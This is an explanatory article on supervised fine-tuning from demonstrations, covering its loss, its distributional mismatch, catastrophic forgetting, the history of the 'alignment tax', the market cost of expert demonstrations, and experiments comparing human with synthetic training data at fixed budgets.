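# Supervised fine-tuning on expert demonstrations: data cost, distributional mismatch and the alignment tax

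## Fine-tuning on demonstrations and its three costs

Developers build many AI assistants partly through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They start with a base model, a language model that has already learned to predict text, and train it to reproduce full answers to prompts. Each pair of prompt and answer is called a demonstration. The answers may come from experts, ordinary contractors or another model.

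The method is simple and turns a text predictor into something that answers questions, but it has three drawbacks. Good demonstrations are expensive, they often differ from anything the base model would have written, and training on them can weaken abilities the model already had.

### From predicting text to imitating answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a loss over an enormous body of text. The RLHF Book's *Definitions & Background* defines this loss as the negative sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens that actually came next.

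Pretraining produces a model that continues documents. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* gives the example of a base model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with "What is the capital of Germany?". This is a good continuation, since some documents are lists of quiz questions, but it is useless as an answer.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) described a remedy in three steps. First, they hired 40 contractors to write demonstrations and fine-tuned GPT-3, which had only been pretrained, on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. Next, the contractors ranked answers from the resulting models, and the researchers trained a separate model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used those predictions as the score in reinforcement learning to improve the fine-tuned model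 further, which produced InstructGPT. "Base model" is a relative term, though, because many later experiments start with a model that has already gone through steps like these and fine-tune it again on something new.

SFT keeps the loss from pretraining and changes the text. A chapter from the publisher Manning notes two practical differences: developers use much smaller batches, and they mask the prompt, so that only the tokens of the answer count towards the loss. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss is

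L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Suppose the demonstrated answer to the question about France has three tokens, "It", "is" and "Paris". The base model gives "It" a probability of 0.2, "is" a probability of 0.9 after "It", and "Paris" a probability of 0.5 after "It is". The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −1.61, −0.11 and −0.69, so the loss, which is their negative sum, is 2.41. Equivalently, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the three, 0.09, and its negative logarithm is 2.41. If updates raise the three probabilities to 0.6, 0.95 and 0.8, the loss falls to 0.79.

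In the same example, training pushes hardest on "It", a word that has nothing to do with France. The model converts a raw score for each candidate token into a probability p, and the slope of the loss with respect to the demonstrated token's score is p − 1. The push therefore has size 0.8 on "It", 0.1 on "is" and 0.5 on "Paris". The base model may already have been likely to answer "Paris" straight away, in which case much of this update teaches it the contractor's habit of writing full sentences.

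### Whose text the model learns from

Researchers classify training methods by the source of the training text. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a "policy", a rule for choosing outputs. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* defines on-policy training as training on samples from the model itself, with some reward attached, and off-policy training as imitating target outputs from an external source. SFT on expert demonstrations is off-policy.

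Reinforcement learning (RL) is the main on-policy method. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a program or a trained scoring model gives each one a reward. The update then raises the probability of answers that did better than average and lowers the probability of the others. For example, if correct answers to an arithmetic problem get a reward of 1, wrong ones get 0, and two of four answers are correct, the average is 0.5. Each correct answer then gets a weight of +0.5 and each wrong one −0.5 (some versions rescale these numbers). No one has to write example answers, but someone has to supply a way to score the model's answers, and the model must sometimes succeed on its own or there is nothing to reinforce.

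*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares the SFT and RL losses, which both contain the term −log p(y | x). In SFT, y comes from the demonstrator and the term always has a weight of 1, whereas in RL, y comes from the model and the weight may be negative. An experiment that only compares SFT with RL therefore changes both the source of the text and the presence of negative examples at once.

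The distinction between on-policy and off-policy data is also a matter of degree. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, include a form of SFT in which the starting model writes the answers and a checker discards the wrong ones. Those answers are on-policy only for the first update, because training then changes the model while the answers stay fixed. Sampling new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts gives what they call approximately on-policy data. An SFT loss can be used with any of these datasets.

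### What the loss rewards

To say how far a demonstrator's text lies from a model's, researchers mostly use the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). For two distributions P and Q over possible answers,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

The divergence is an average over answers drawn from P, so the order of the two distributions matters. Suppose a demonstrator gives answers A and B equally often, while the model gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. With the demonstrator as P, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or 0.51. With the model as P, it is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or 0.37.

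The gap widens as the model gives B less probability. When the model gives A a probability of 0.99 and B a probability of 0.01, the divergence with the demonstrator first is 1.61, and it grows without limit as the probability of B approaches zero. The divergence with the model first is 0.64 and cannot exceed 0.69.

SFT minimises the "forward" KL, the version with the demonstrator first. Chen and colleagues prove this briefly by showing that the expected SFT loss equals the forward KL plus the entropy of the demonstrator's distribution, which does not depend on the model. In the example, the loss starts at 1.20, of which 0.69 is the demonstrator's own variability, which no training can remove, and 0.51 is divergence. The forward KL is called "mode-covering", a mode being a cluster of likely answers, because it heavily penalises giving almost no probability to any answer the demonstrator sometimes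 gives. The model therefore has to spread its probability over everything the demonstrator writes, including lapses and mannerisms.

RL corresponds to the other direction, at least in its common form with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising the "reverse" KL, from the model to a target distribution. That target is the starting model's distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled to sum to one, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Reverse KL is "mode-seeking". Wolfe explains in *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs* that the model can collect a high reward on the answers it gives and ignore other good ones.

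A mode-covering method such as SFT need not preserve old abilities, because its loss covers only the demonstrator's answers to the demonstrated prompts. If no demonstration involves translation, the loss has no term for translation. Studies of forgetting often report a different KL, between the base model and the fine-tuned model, which measures how far training has moved the model rather than how well it matches the demonstrator.

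### Two mismatches

The word "mismatch" covers two problems in this literature, and people often run them together.

The distributional mismatch that matters most for forgetting is between the demonstrations and the text the base model would have produced for the same prompts. A chemist's terse solution may be correct but improbable under a model that usually reasons in numbered steps. The loss on the demonstrations before any training roughly measures this mismatch, and the larger the mismatch, the larger the pushes described above.

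The other mismatch is between contexts. During SFT the model predicts each token from the demonstrator's previous tokens, but when it generates alone it predicts each token from its own. If it writes something no demonstrator would have written, it has to continue from a context it was not trained on, a problem called exposure bias. Fu, Huang and colleagues similarly argue that, for models that reason or act at length, the training signal has to stay informative on the prefixes the model itself produces. This concern predates language models. Shenfeld and colleagues credit Ross and co-authors (2011) with the seminal result that, in sequential decisions, on-policy learning can do better than learning from a fixed dataset even when the same expert supervises both. Later mathematical work studies how such errors compound.

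Either can occur without the other. A one-token answer has no earlier answer tokens that could be wrong, yet the model may still give the expert's token a very low probability. Conversely, even if fine-tuning leads the model to give every demonstrated token a probability of 0.99, its chance of reproducing a 1,000-token demonstration exactly is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 0.004 per cent, so nearly every answer will depart from the demonstration somewhere. Most departures are harmless, since a correct answer can be worded in many ways, but SFT gives the model no practice in recovering from the harmful ones.

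Better imitation therefore narrows the first gap on the training prompts but leaves the second partly open. Fixing one gap does not necessarily fix the other, but training on the model's own samples affects both, which may be why people still confuse them.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The third cost is catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of earlier abilities when a neural network trains on something new. Both Chen's and Shenfeld's groups trace the idea to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. Roughly, forgetting happens because the same weights serve many tasks, and an update that lowers the loss on the new examples changes those weights regardless of what else depends on them. Wolfe adds that further training often does harm when the data come from a new distribution, but rarely when they resemble the original data.

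To measure the alignment tax, Chen and colleagues test the model on tasks other than the one they train it on, before and after training, and average the drops in accuracy. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) does the same calculation on a suite of general benchmarks and counts any drop as catastrophic forgetting. Even a drop of half a point meets that definition, though "catastrophic" suggests a larger one.

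An average score can also hide a loss on one benchmark behind a gain on another. It covers only the abilities tested, so a finding of no forgetting applies only to those abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues concede that the set of prior tasks in a large model is vast or even unbounded, and they treat their benchmarks as proxies.

### The alignment tax

When fine-tuning is meant to make a model behave as people want, the loss of ability is also called the alignment tax. The term now has several meanings because of its history.

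The idea of an alignment tax began as a claim about development time, though Yudkowsky (2017) did not call it a tax. He argued in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, on the website Arbital, that aligning an advanced AI takes extra code and extra testing and rules out doing everything the fastest way. He proposed that a careful project would take longer than one that cut every corner, by at least 50 per cent or two years, whichever was less.

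The earliest use of the phrase in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry is from a talk the computer scientist Paul Christiano gave at the EA Global conference in August 2019. According to the entry, Christiano attributed the idea to Yudkowsky. A natural guess is that he had the Arbital page in mind. He used the term for the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is simply competent, which he described as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

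Christiano posted the talk that October as *AI alignment landscape*, and in a comment on the post, Rohin Shah described the tax as "extra technical cost for safety". According to the LessWrong page *alignment tax*, developers can accept the tax or researchers can reduce it. *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020), the published version of the talk, discusses two ways to reduce it: algorithms that are easier to align, and methods for aligning existing algorithms without losing performance.

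Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, made this measurable on a benchmark. They were concerned that alignment might impose a "tax" on performance, leaving aligned models weaker than raw ones. They placed 14 fictional conversations with a polite, helpful assistant, about 4,600 words in all, before each task and compared scores with and without them. On two tests of Python coding, the smaller models did worse with the conversations, but the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On a test of predicting words in text, the conversations lowered scores slightly, and model size made little difference. About three months later, Ouyang and colleagues used the term in this narrow sense to describe InstructGPT's lower scores on certain tasks.

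*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) later defined the tax in the narrow sense as the score on a general evaluation suite before safety training minus the score after it. Other researchers call the same difference forgetting, but the two concepts are distinct. Askell and colleagues found a tax from prompting alone, which changes no weights and so cannot cause forgetting. Forgetting can also happen without alignment, as when a model gets worse at arithmetic while being trained on chemistry.

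*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the "safety tax" as general performance that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice". The word "inevitably" should not be part of the definition, because whether the sacrifice is inevitable is a question for experiments.

The broad sense of "alignment tax" remained in use, and only this sense includes the price of data. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, one of the two team leads on InstructGPT, took the tax to be any additional cost of aligning a system and divided it into performance taxes, development taxes and time-to-deployment taxes.

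A performance tax is the familiar drop against an unaligned baseline. It can be negative, since alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores. Leike also proposed measuring it as the extra computation that the aligned model needs to recover its old score. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 per cent. (His other example, four answers on a tenth of all tasks, should by the same reckoning come to 30 per cent; the post has 40.)

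Development taxes include researchers' time, computing, payment for human feedback, and the work of hiring and managing the people who give it. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 per cent as much as developing GPT-3. He thought most of this cost didn't depend on the model's size, so it would be a smaller share of the total for a more expensive model. The time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one. This was about nine months for GPT-3 and about three by the time he wrote. Collecting demonstrations was one of the steps that had to happen in sequence.

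On this accounting, a contractor's fee for writing a demonstration is an alignment tax, and so is a lost benchmark point. But if a laboratory pays chemists to write worked solutions only because it wants a model that is better at chemistry, the fee is an ordinary development cost. The demonstrations and their effects on the model look the same in both cases, so evidence from one can inform the other.

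The three costs are the price of demonstrations, their mismatch with the base model's own text, and the loss of earlier abilities. Evidence on price comes from price records and experiments with fixed budgets. Theory and controlled experiments that vary the author of the text address the mismatch and its link to the loss of abilities. Before-and-after tests, studies of network internals and trials of remedies examine the loss itself. Laboratories' own reports touch on all three costs. Researchers disagree most sharply over whether models lose abilities because they train on another author's text or because of how developers tune the training, for instance through the learning rate, which controls the size of each update.

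## Records of what expert demonstrations cost

Developers seldom publish what they pay for demonstrations, so outsiders have to estimate it from research papers, job advertisements, press reports on company accounts and interviews with the workers.

### The parts of the price

Writing time is only part of the bill. Someone has to find a prompt that a real user might send, preferably one that the model handles badly. The developer, or a company it pays, has to recruit writers, test them and teach them the house rules. After the writer finishes, a second person checks the answer, and if the two disagree somebody has to settle it. Some answers never make it into the dataset. Roughly, then, each usable demonstration costs

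F/N + (P + w·h + v·r) / a

F is the fixed cost of recruiting, screening and training, spread over N usable demonstrations. P is the cost of the prompt, h is the hours of writing at an hourly rate of w, and r is the hours of review, including time spent on disagreements, at an hourly rate of v. The last term, a, is the share of answers that pass review. If reviewers reject half the answers, each one that passes bears the cost of two.

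### What OpenAI bought for InstructGPT

InstructGPT is an old but well-documented case. Ouyang and colleagues describe nearly every term in this formula but give no dollar figure for any of them.

Few customers of the original GPT-3 sent it instructions, so the contractors had to write the first prompts themselves. They made up arbitrary tasks, wrote instructions with several worked question-and-answer pairs, and wrote prompts to match the uses that people had described when they joined OpenAI's waiting list. Once an early model was running, its users supplied prompts for free through a test page with a warning that their text might be used for training. The team still had to filter out near-duplicates and personal information. Contractors wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in the SFT training set, and customers wrote the other 1,430.

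OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs and wrote answers to sensitive prompts. The researchers looked for 75 per cent agreement with their own judgements and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers, but these were soft cutoffs and the final choice was subjective. New contractors went through onboarding, worked from detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. OpenAI kept the team small because it is easier to stay in close contact with a few people who do the task full-time.

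These contractors were not the kind of experts that laboratories now hire. Of the 19 who answered a survey about themselves, seven had a master's degree and none had a doctorate. The researchers generally told them to skip evaluations that required expertise they lacked.

The answers were also short. For prompts that contractors wrote, half the demonstrations had 18 tokens or fewer, and the average was 38. For customers' prompts, the average was 88. Many of the tasks were things like labelling the sentiment of a tweet, and the researchers made several training items from each instruction by combining it with different sets of worked examples. People therefore wrote less than the figure of about 13,000 demonstrations suggests. Multiplying the counts by the average lengths, and including the validation set, gives about 620,000 tokens, or around 470,000 words, the length of a handful of novels.

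Even these hand-picked contractors often disagreed. When two of them compared the same model outputs, they agreed 72.6 per cent of the time. This doesn't mean they were careless, since researchers in an earlier OpenAI project on summaries agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time. A developer can pay several people to judge each item and look into the differences, but Ouyang and colleagues mostly paid for one judgement per comparison, citing cost. The agreement figure covers only rankings. Agreement is harder to measure for demonstrations, because two people answering the same prompt will almost never write the same words.

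Fine-tuning took far less computation than pretraining. Training the largest SFT model, with 175 billion parameters, took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day). This was about 0.13 per cent of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to pretrain GPT-3. The final reinforcement learning run used 60 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.6 per cent.

This is largely why Ouyang and colleagues called the cost of alignment "modest relative to pretraining". They meant the whole procedure, including data collection and experimental runs, which they put at a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3. They were also weighing the cost against the benefits. Their contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger, so spending on alignment seemed more cost-effective than spending on larger models,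 at least for the language tasks that OpenAI's customers brought.

The compute figures alone don't support the whole claim, however, because they exclude labour costs. Leike guessed that the work cost 5 to 20 per cent as much as developing GPT-3. If that is right, the two final training runs, which used under 2 per cent of GPT-3's computation, were a small part of the spending, and most of the money went on staff, contractors and experiments.

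### Hourly rates

By late 2025 the work paid more. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) described how Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing were recruiting bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, and paying some of them hundreds of dollars an hour. These vendors find, test and manage the experts, and sell the results to AI laboratories.

The pay rates that get press coverage come from the top of the market. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report from October, lists advertisements offering $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to condensed matter physicists and up to $120 to software engineers. Mercor has paid poets $150 an hour, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, an interview with the company's chief executive.

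A broader picture comes from AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks the vendors' public job boards. On 4 December 2026 it counted 3,988 open roles that stated an hourly rate. The median for mathematics and science work open to US residents was $90. For the same profession, though, the median rate depends enormously on the vendor:

| Field | Highest vendor median | Lowest vendor median | Vendors compared |
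|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

Geography explains only part of the spread. These medians include roles in every country, but even among roles open to US residents, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 an hour for law, medicine and finance combined, and Volga Partners advertised $24. "Lawyer" presumably covers very different jobs, from drafting a hard case to filling in a checklist about someone else's answer. So there is no standard hourly rate for experts, and a dataset budget based on a single advertisement could be wrong by a factor of ten.

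### What the advertisements leave out

An advertised rate also isn't enough to calculate a worker's earnings, which depend on how many hours the worker gets, whether the rate lasts, and how much of the work is paid.

The fullest account is the journalist Josh Dzieza's feature *You Could Be Next*, published by The Verge and New York Magazine in March 2026. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for it. *Their New Job Is Teaching AI to Replace Them*, published on the Chinese portal ifeng on 6 October 2026, is a translation of the feature, with the same workers, pseudonyms and figures. A blog had already quoted the English text on 10 March, under the headline *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers*. The two versions are therefore a single source, and the pay they describe dates from 2025 and early 2026.

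The workers Dzieza describes usually spent several hours on a task. One of them, a retail expert, had to devise requests that a model would fail. Her target time fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half, which cut the recorded labour cost of each task by more than half. But she switched off the software that tracked her hours and got help from chatbots. Chris, a television writer, also turned the tracker off when he ran over, and finished the work unpaid. Suppose a worker on $45 an hour takes five hours over a task with a limit of three and a half. The worker receives $157.50, or $31.50 for each hour worked, and a laboratory that studied the records would underestimate how long good work takes.

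Rates can also drop after people have started. About 5,000 workers were tagging Instagram videos for Meta through Mercor at $21 an hour when the company ended the project in early November 2025. It then invited them to do the same job for $16. Tagging is well below expert work, but a writer whom Dzieza calls Katya also lost $8 an hour when she moved to a project that was more demanding but otherwise nearly identical to an earlier one. Nearly everyone Dzieza spoke to described the same pattern of rising requirements, shorter time limits and falling pay.

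Some of this comes from how laboratories buy data. A laboratory finds its model is weak at chemistry and asks a vendor for chemists, who produce a batch and then wait while the laboratory trains on it. The next order may have different instructions that make each task slower, so the vendor's quoted price no longer covers the work and the vendor puts pressure on its workers. The laboratory may also cancel the project. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined. The cost of finished datasets includes what vendors spent recruiting and instructing people for cancelled projects.

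Dzieza's sample is limited because most of the workers were pseudonymous and people with grievances may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Mercor's spokesperson attributed many of the complaints to workers expecting a full-time job from project-based contracts. Some workers earn well, including a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

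Secrecy makes all this hard to check, because an outsider can't match a payment to a dataset, or a dataset to a model. Vendors' contracts forbid workers to identify the client, even to colleagues, and one Mercor agreement lets them describe their work only in the vaguest terms. Workers often don't know who the client is. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry for about a decade, told Dzieza that the secrecy helps laboratories keep prices down, since workers who can't prove what they have done can't use it to ask for more.

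### The money going through the vendors

Total payments to contractors are easier to find than prices for demonstrations. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* reported that Mercor was paying its contractors over $1.5 million a day in November 2025. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported that the figure had passed $4 million a day by August 2026, spread over 30,000 people.

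Mercor itself reported these payouts, but they fit with accounts that The Information obtained and the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi summarised in *The AI "Data Factory" Behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91 per cent of it came from companies that build foundation models. By June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year. About two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors, which would be $3.7 million a day at that rate.

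Dividing $4 million by 30,000 gives an average of $133 per contractor per day, or a little over an hour and a half of work at $85 an hour. Either most contractors work short or irregular hours, or most earn far less than the advertisements for specialists suggest, and probably both.

Mercor is one of many vendors. Dzieza describes vendors competing for contracts worth tens of millions of dollars each from about half a dozen AI companies. Chinese laboratories also buy from American vendors, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest laboratories spend about $500 million a year doing so. Investors expect more growth. In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation a year earlier, as its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*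 (Foody, 2026).

None of these totals is a total for demonstrations.

### What the experts now produce

The experts' work now includes much more than writing answers for a model to copy. Many of the workers Dzieza describes wrote rubrics, which are detailed checklists of what a good answer to a particular prompt must contain. Others graded the rubrics, or used them to grade chatbots' answers. Some wrote ideal answers, called "golden outputs", and some wrote "reasoning traces", which list each step they had taken, worded as a chatbot's reasoning. Golden outputs and reasoning traces are demonstrations if a laboratory trains its model to reproduce them. A laboratory can also keep a golden output as a reference for grading without its author knowing.

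Laboratories made the change because chatbots trained on contractors' answers and grades had become good at sounding clever without becoming reliable. Programming was an exception, since a computer can run code and check whether it works, which lets a model learn by trial and error. There is no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so laboratories began paying professionals to write rubrics describing what would count as a good one. A demonstration supplies one answer, while a rubric lets a grading model score any number of attempts at the same prompt, and those scores serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

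Experts also build the tasks. In what Mercor calls world-building, a group of bankers or consultants plays the staff of an imaginary company and produces a hundred or more emails, slide decks and forecasts. One team invented a mining company that was deciding whether to go into data centres. Another team then uses the documents to set problems that a model can't solve, and writes the rubrics and ideal answers. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a public test of tax work, has 50 simulated cases and 1,789 files. In one case, which someone needed to know tax to write, a client asks whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly found that both dates met the residence rule for a large tax exemption, but it failed to warn her that a delay could lose her the exemption, because she would stop qualifying the following August.

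Such tasks get more expensive as models improve. Dzieza describes a linguist on Mercor or a competitor who used to submit three or four rubrics a week for prompts that defeated the model. Late in 2025 he was lucky to manage one, because the model kept finding the right papers even on obscure languages. If his weekly hours stayed the same, the labour cost of each rubric at least tripled. Demonstrations should also get more expensive, at least when a laboratory only wants answers to questions its model gets wrong.

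Spending has moved away from demonstrations, but the size of the shift is unknown. In his interview on Conversations with Tyler, Foody discusses why laboratories need rubrics more than raw text, and in July 2026 Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, a start-up that designs simulated environments for reinforcement learning. Mercor's reported revenue is split by type of customer, and neither that split nor the Forbes estimate for Chinese laboratories gives a separate figure for environments. Spending on demonstrations may not even be separable from other spending, because the same person often does all the work on a task. On Katya's first project, each task consisted of a prompt, an ideal response and a checklist, and nobody would have recorded how many hours went into the demonstration.

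Buyers can't be sure that an expert wrote the answers, either. Vendors ban the use of AI, but their employees told Dzieza that screening it out is a constant battle. The retail expert asked one chatbot for help with a prompt and had another make it sound more human. A laboratory may therefore pay human rates for some text that a model wrote.

### An illustrative budget

As a hypothetical example, suppose a laboratory wants 10,000 expert answers. Each takes two hours to write and one hour to review, and writers and reviewers both earn $85 an hour, a little under the median rate advertised for mathematics and science. Each answer costs 3 × $85 = $255, and the whole set costs $2.55 million.

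That leaves out several terms of the formula. If reviewers reject a quarter of the answers, the laboratory must pay for 13,333 to get 10,000, which raises the cost to $3.4 million. If it buys through a vendor that passes on two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, as Mercor does, the price rises by half, to $5.1 million. Finding prompts and screening the experts would add to this.

Time per answer affects the cost far more than the number of answers. Ten thousand answers of 18 tokens, at five minutes each and $20 an hour, would cost about $17,000 before review. The cost rises to millions of dollars when the questions are hard and the answers long. A university group or a small company cannot afford $5 million, which is one reason many have a model write the answers for a fraction of the price. A leading laboratory can afford it easily, since the $2.55 million in wages is less than Mercor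 pays out in a day.

### Pricing all the training text

In the position paper *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They put the cost at 10 to 1,000 times that of training the models, though some ratios were higher, such as 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3.

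They assumed that people write 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. This comes to about a fifth of a cent per word, or $2.1 billion for a trillion words. They intended this to be a large underestimate. Thirty words a minute is a slow typing speed, but it leaves no time for thought. At that pace, they would have written their own paper in two hours, and they say in a footnote that it took "considerably longer". The same method puts the cost of writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but its publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition.

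Although the price per word is surely too low, the method may count too many words, because it assumes that a developer who had to pay would still want the same quantity of text. Web pages contain a lot of repetition that nobody would commission, and Kandpal and Raffel cite an experiment in which a model could be trained on the same text four times with little loss of quality. Buying a quarter of the text would lower the ratio of writing cost to training cost from, for example, 10 to 2.5, so writing the text would still cost more than training on it.

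Kandpal and Raffel think developers owe this money, but they also present the opposing view that a model learns from text much as an engineer learns from a blog post, and that an engineer who gets promoted as a result owes the blogger nothing. Hardly anyone has paid this money, because developers took most of the text from the web for free.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI call human data a modest expense and Kandpal and Raffel call it the largest, but both can be right because they are pricing different texts. Ouyang and colleagues compared the cost of the demonstrations, rankings and fine-tuning runs with the cost of making GPT-3. Kandpal and Raffel compared the cost of the enormous body of text used in pretraining with the cost of training. Demonstrations can easily cost less than a pretraining run, even though the pretraining text would cost far more than the run if someone had to buy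 it.

At Kandpal and Raffel's rate, InstructGPT's 470,000 words of demonstrations would take 260 hours to type and cost $1,000. The true cost must have been many times higher, because this figure leaves out screening the writers, instructing them and the time they spent thinking. But even a cost 1,000 times higher would be $1 million, while Kandpal and Raffel value the training text of several recent models at more than $10 billion each.

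## Experiments on what a fixed data budget buys

Developers can't work out from the price of a demonstration how much it will improve a model, so researchers spend the same sum in different ways, train a model on each resulting dataset and compare the results. They usually compare data produced by people with synthetic data, which a model has written or labelled.

### Two cents against fifty

In *Unnatural Instructions*, Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison of this kind. They showed an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 three example tasks and had it write a fourth and then answer it. Starting from 15 human examples, they got about 68,000 new ones for roughly two cents each. They assumed that human work costs 50 cents an example, the low end of a range estimated by Kiela and colleagues that excludes indirect costs such as designing the tasks.

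The researchers checked 200 of the synthetic examples and found something wrong with 87. An 11-billion-parameter model trained on 64,000 of them still scored 51.9 on the test set of a large human-curated collection, compared with 54.0 when it was trained on 64,000 examples from that collection. On a separate test of basic language skills, the model scored 42.0 with the synthetic data and 34.6 with the human-curated data. When the two datasets were matched by cost instead of size, training on the synthetic data gave higher scores on both tests.

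The two cents covered only the fee for running the model, but the examples also depended on instruction tuning that OpenAI had already paid for. When the original GPT-3, which lacked that tuning, wrote the answers, the score of the model trained on them fell from 44.2 to 4.1, mainly because GPT-3 often continued past the answer and repeated itself.

### Matching budgets in dollars

Four years later, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared the two sources over a range of budgets. They used three purely pretrained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) and two tasks (replying helpfully in conversation and summarising Reddit posts).

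Each training example had a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. The researchers first used SFT on the better answers, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one while limiting how far the model moves from its state after SFT. A separate language model compared each trained model's output with a reference answer on 2,048 test prompts. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won.

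The estimate of $1.30 per human example is based on a project by Ganguli and colleagues that had spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers for roughly 45,000 items. For the synthetic data, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote the prompts and answers, and a larger model voted 32 times on each pair. This cost 1.0 cent per example for helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summaries. Nearly all of the money went to the voting. Writing the whole helpfulness dataset cost $15.56, while judging it cost $1,052.67. SFT alone needs no labels, so answers for it would have cost about a seventieth as much, but the worse ones would not have been filtered out.

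For helpfulness, $100 bought 76 human examples or about 9,800 synthetic ones. The researchers tested both sources at five budgets from $100 to $1,000, and also tested human data at $13,000, enough for 10,000 examples.

Synthetic data brought most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars, and adding more could make a model worse. When the budget reached $1,000, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 0.876 to 0.794, and the share of its replies that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 per cent. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that a single small generator soon produces little that is new.

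On helpfulness, the best human dataset barely changed the models' performance at any budget up to $1,000. At $13,000, it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. On summaries, human data never caught up with synthetic data. Llama, for example, reached 0.59 with $13,000 of human data and 0.72 with synthetic data. Splitting $13,000 between the two sources nearly always gave worse results than using the better source alone.

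The experiment gives much stronger evidence about the value of human labels than about the value of human demonstrations, because people mostly supplied the judgements in the "human data" and not the text. In HelpSteer3, the best human dataset for helpfulness, annotators followed written guidelines to compare replies from AI assistants. Another dataset, SHP, consists of Reddit comments written by people, with users' votes as labels. Training on SHP left all three models worse than before, but this doesn't show that human writing is bad for training, because forum comments are a poor model for an assistant and users upvote jokes.

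### A purchase that made the model worse

The results for Qwen on summaries show that buying a little human data can be worse than buying none:

| Human examples | Cost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0.41 |
| 76 | $100 | 0.33 |
| 230 | $300 | 0.20 |
| 769 | $1,000 | 0.28 |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 0.31 |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 0.42 |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 0.53 |

A developer who spent $3,900 would have got a worse summariser than the free model they started with. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small training set damages a skill the model already has before there is enough data to improve it. Olmo and Llama could hardly summarise before training, so they had little skill to lose. The damage took only about 29 updates in each of the two training stages, with 230 examples used twice and 16 examples per update.

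The reference summaries come from the same dataset as the human training examples, so a model that imitated that dataset perfectly would win about half its comparisons. A win rate of 0.53 is therefore roughly what successful imitation should give. Qwen scored well above this when trained on synthetic data, so the judge evidently preferred the style of the synthetic summaries. The apparent failure to learn from human data may partly reflect the judge's lower rating of a style the model learned successfully.

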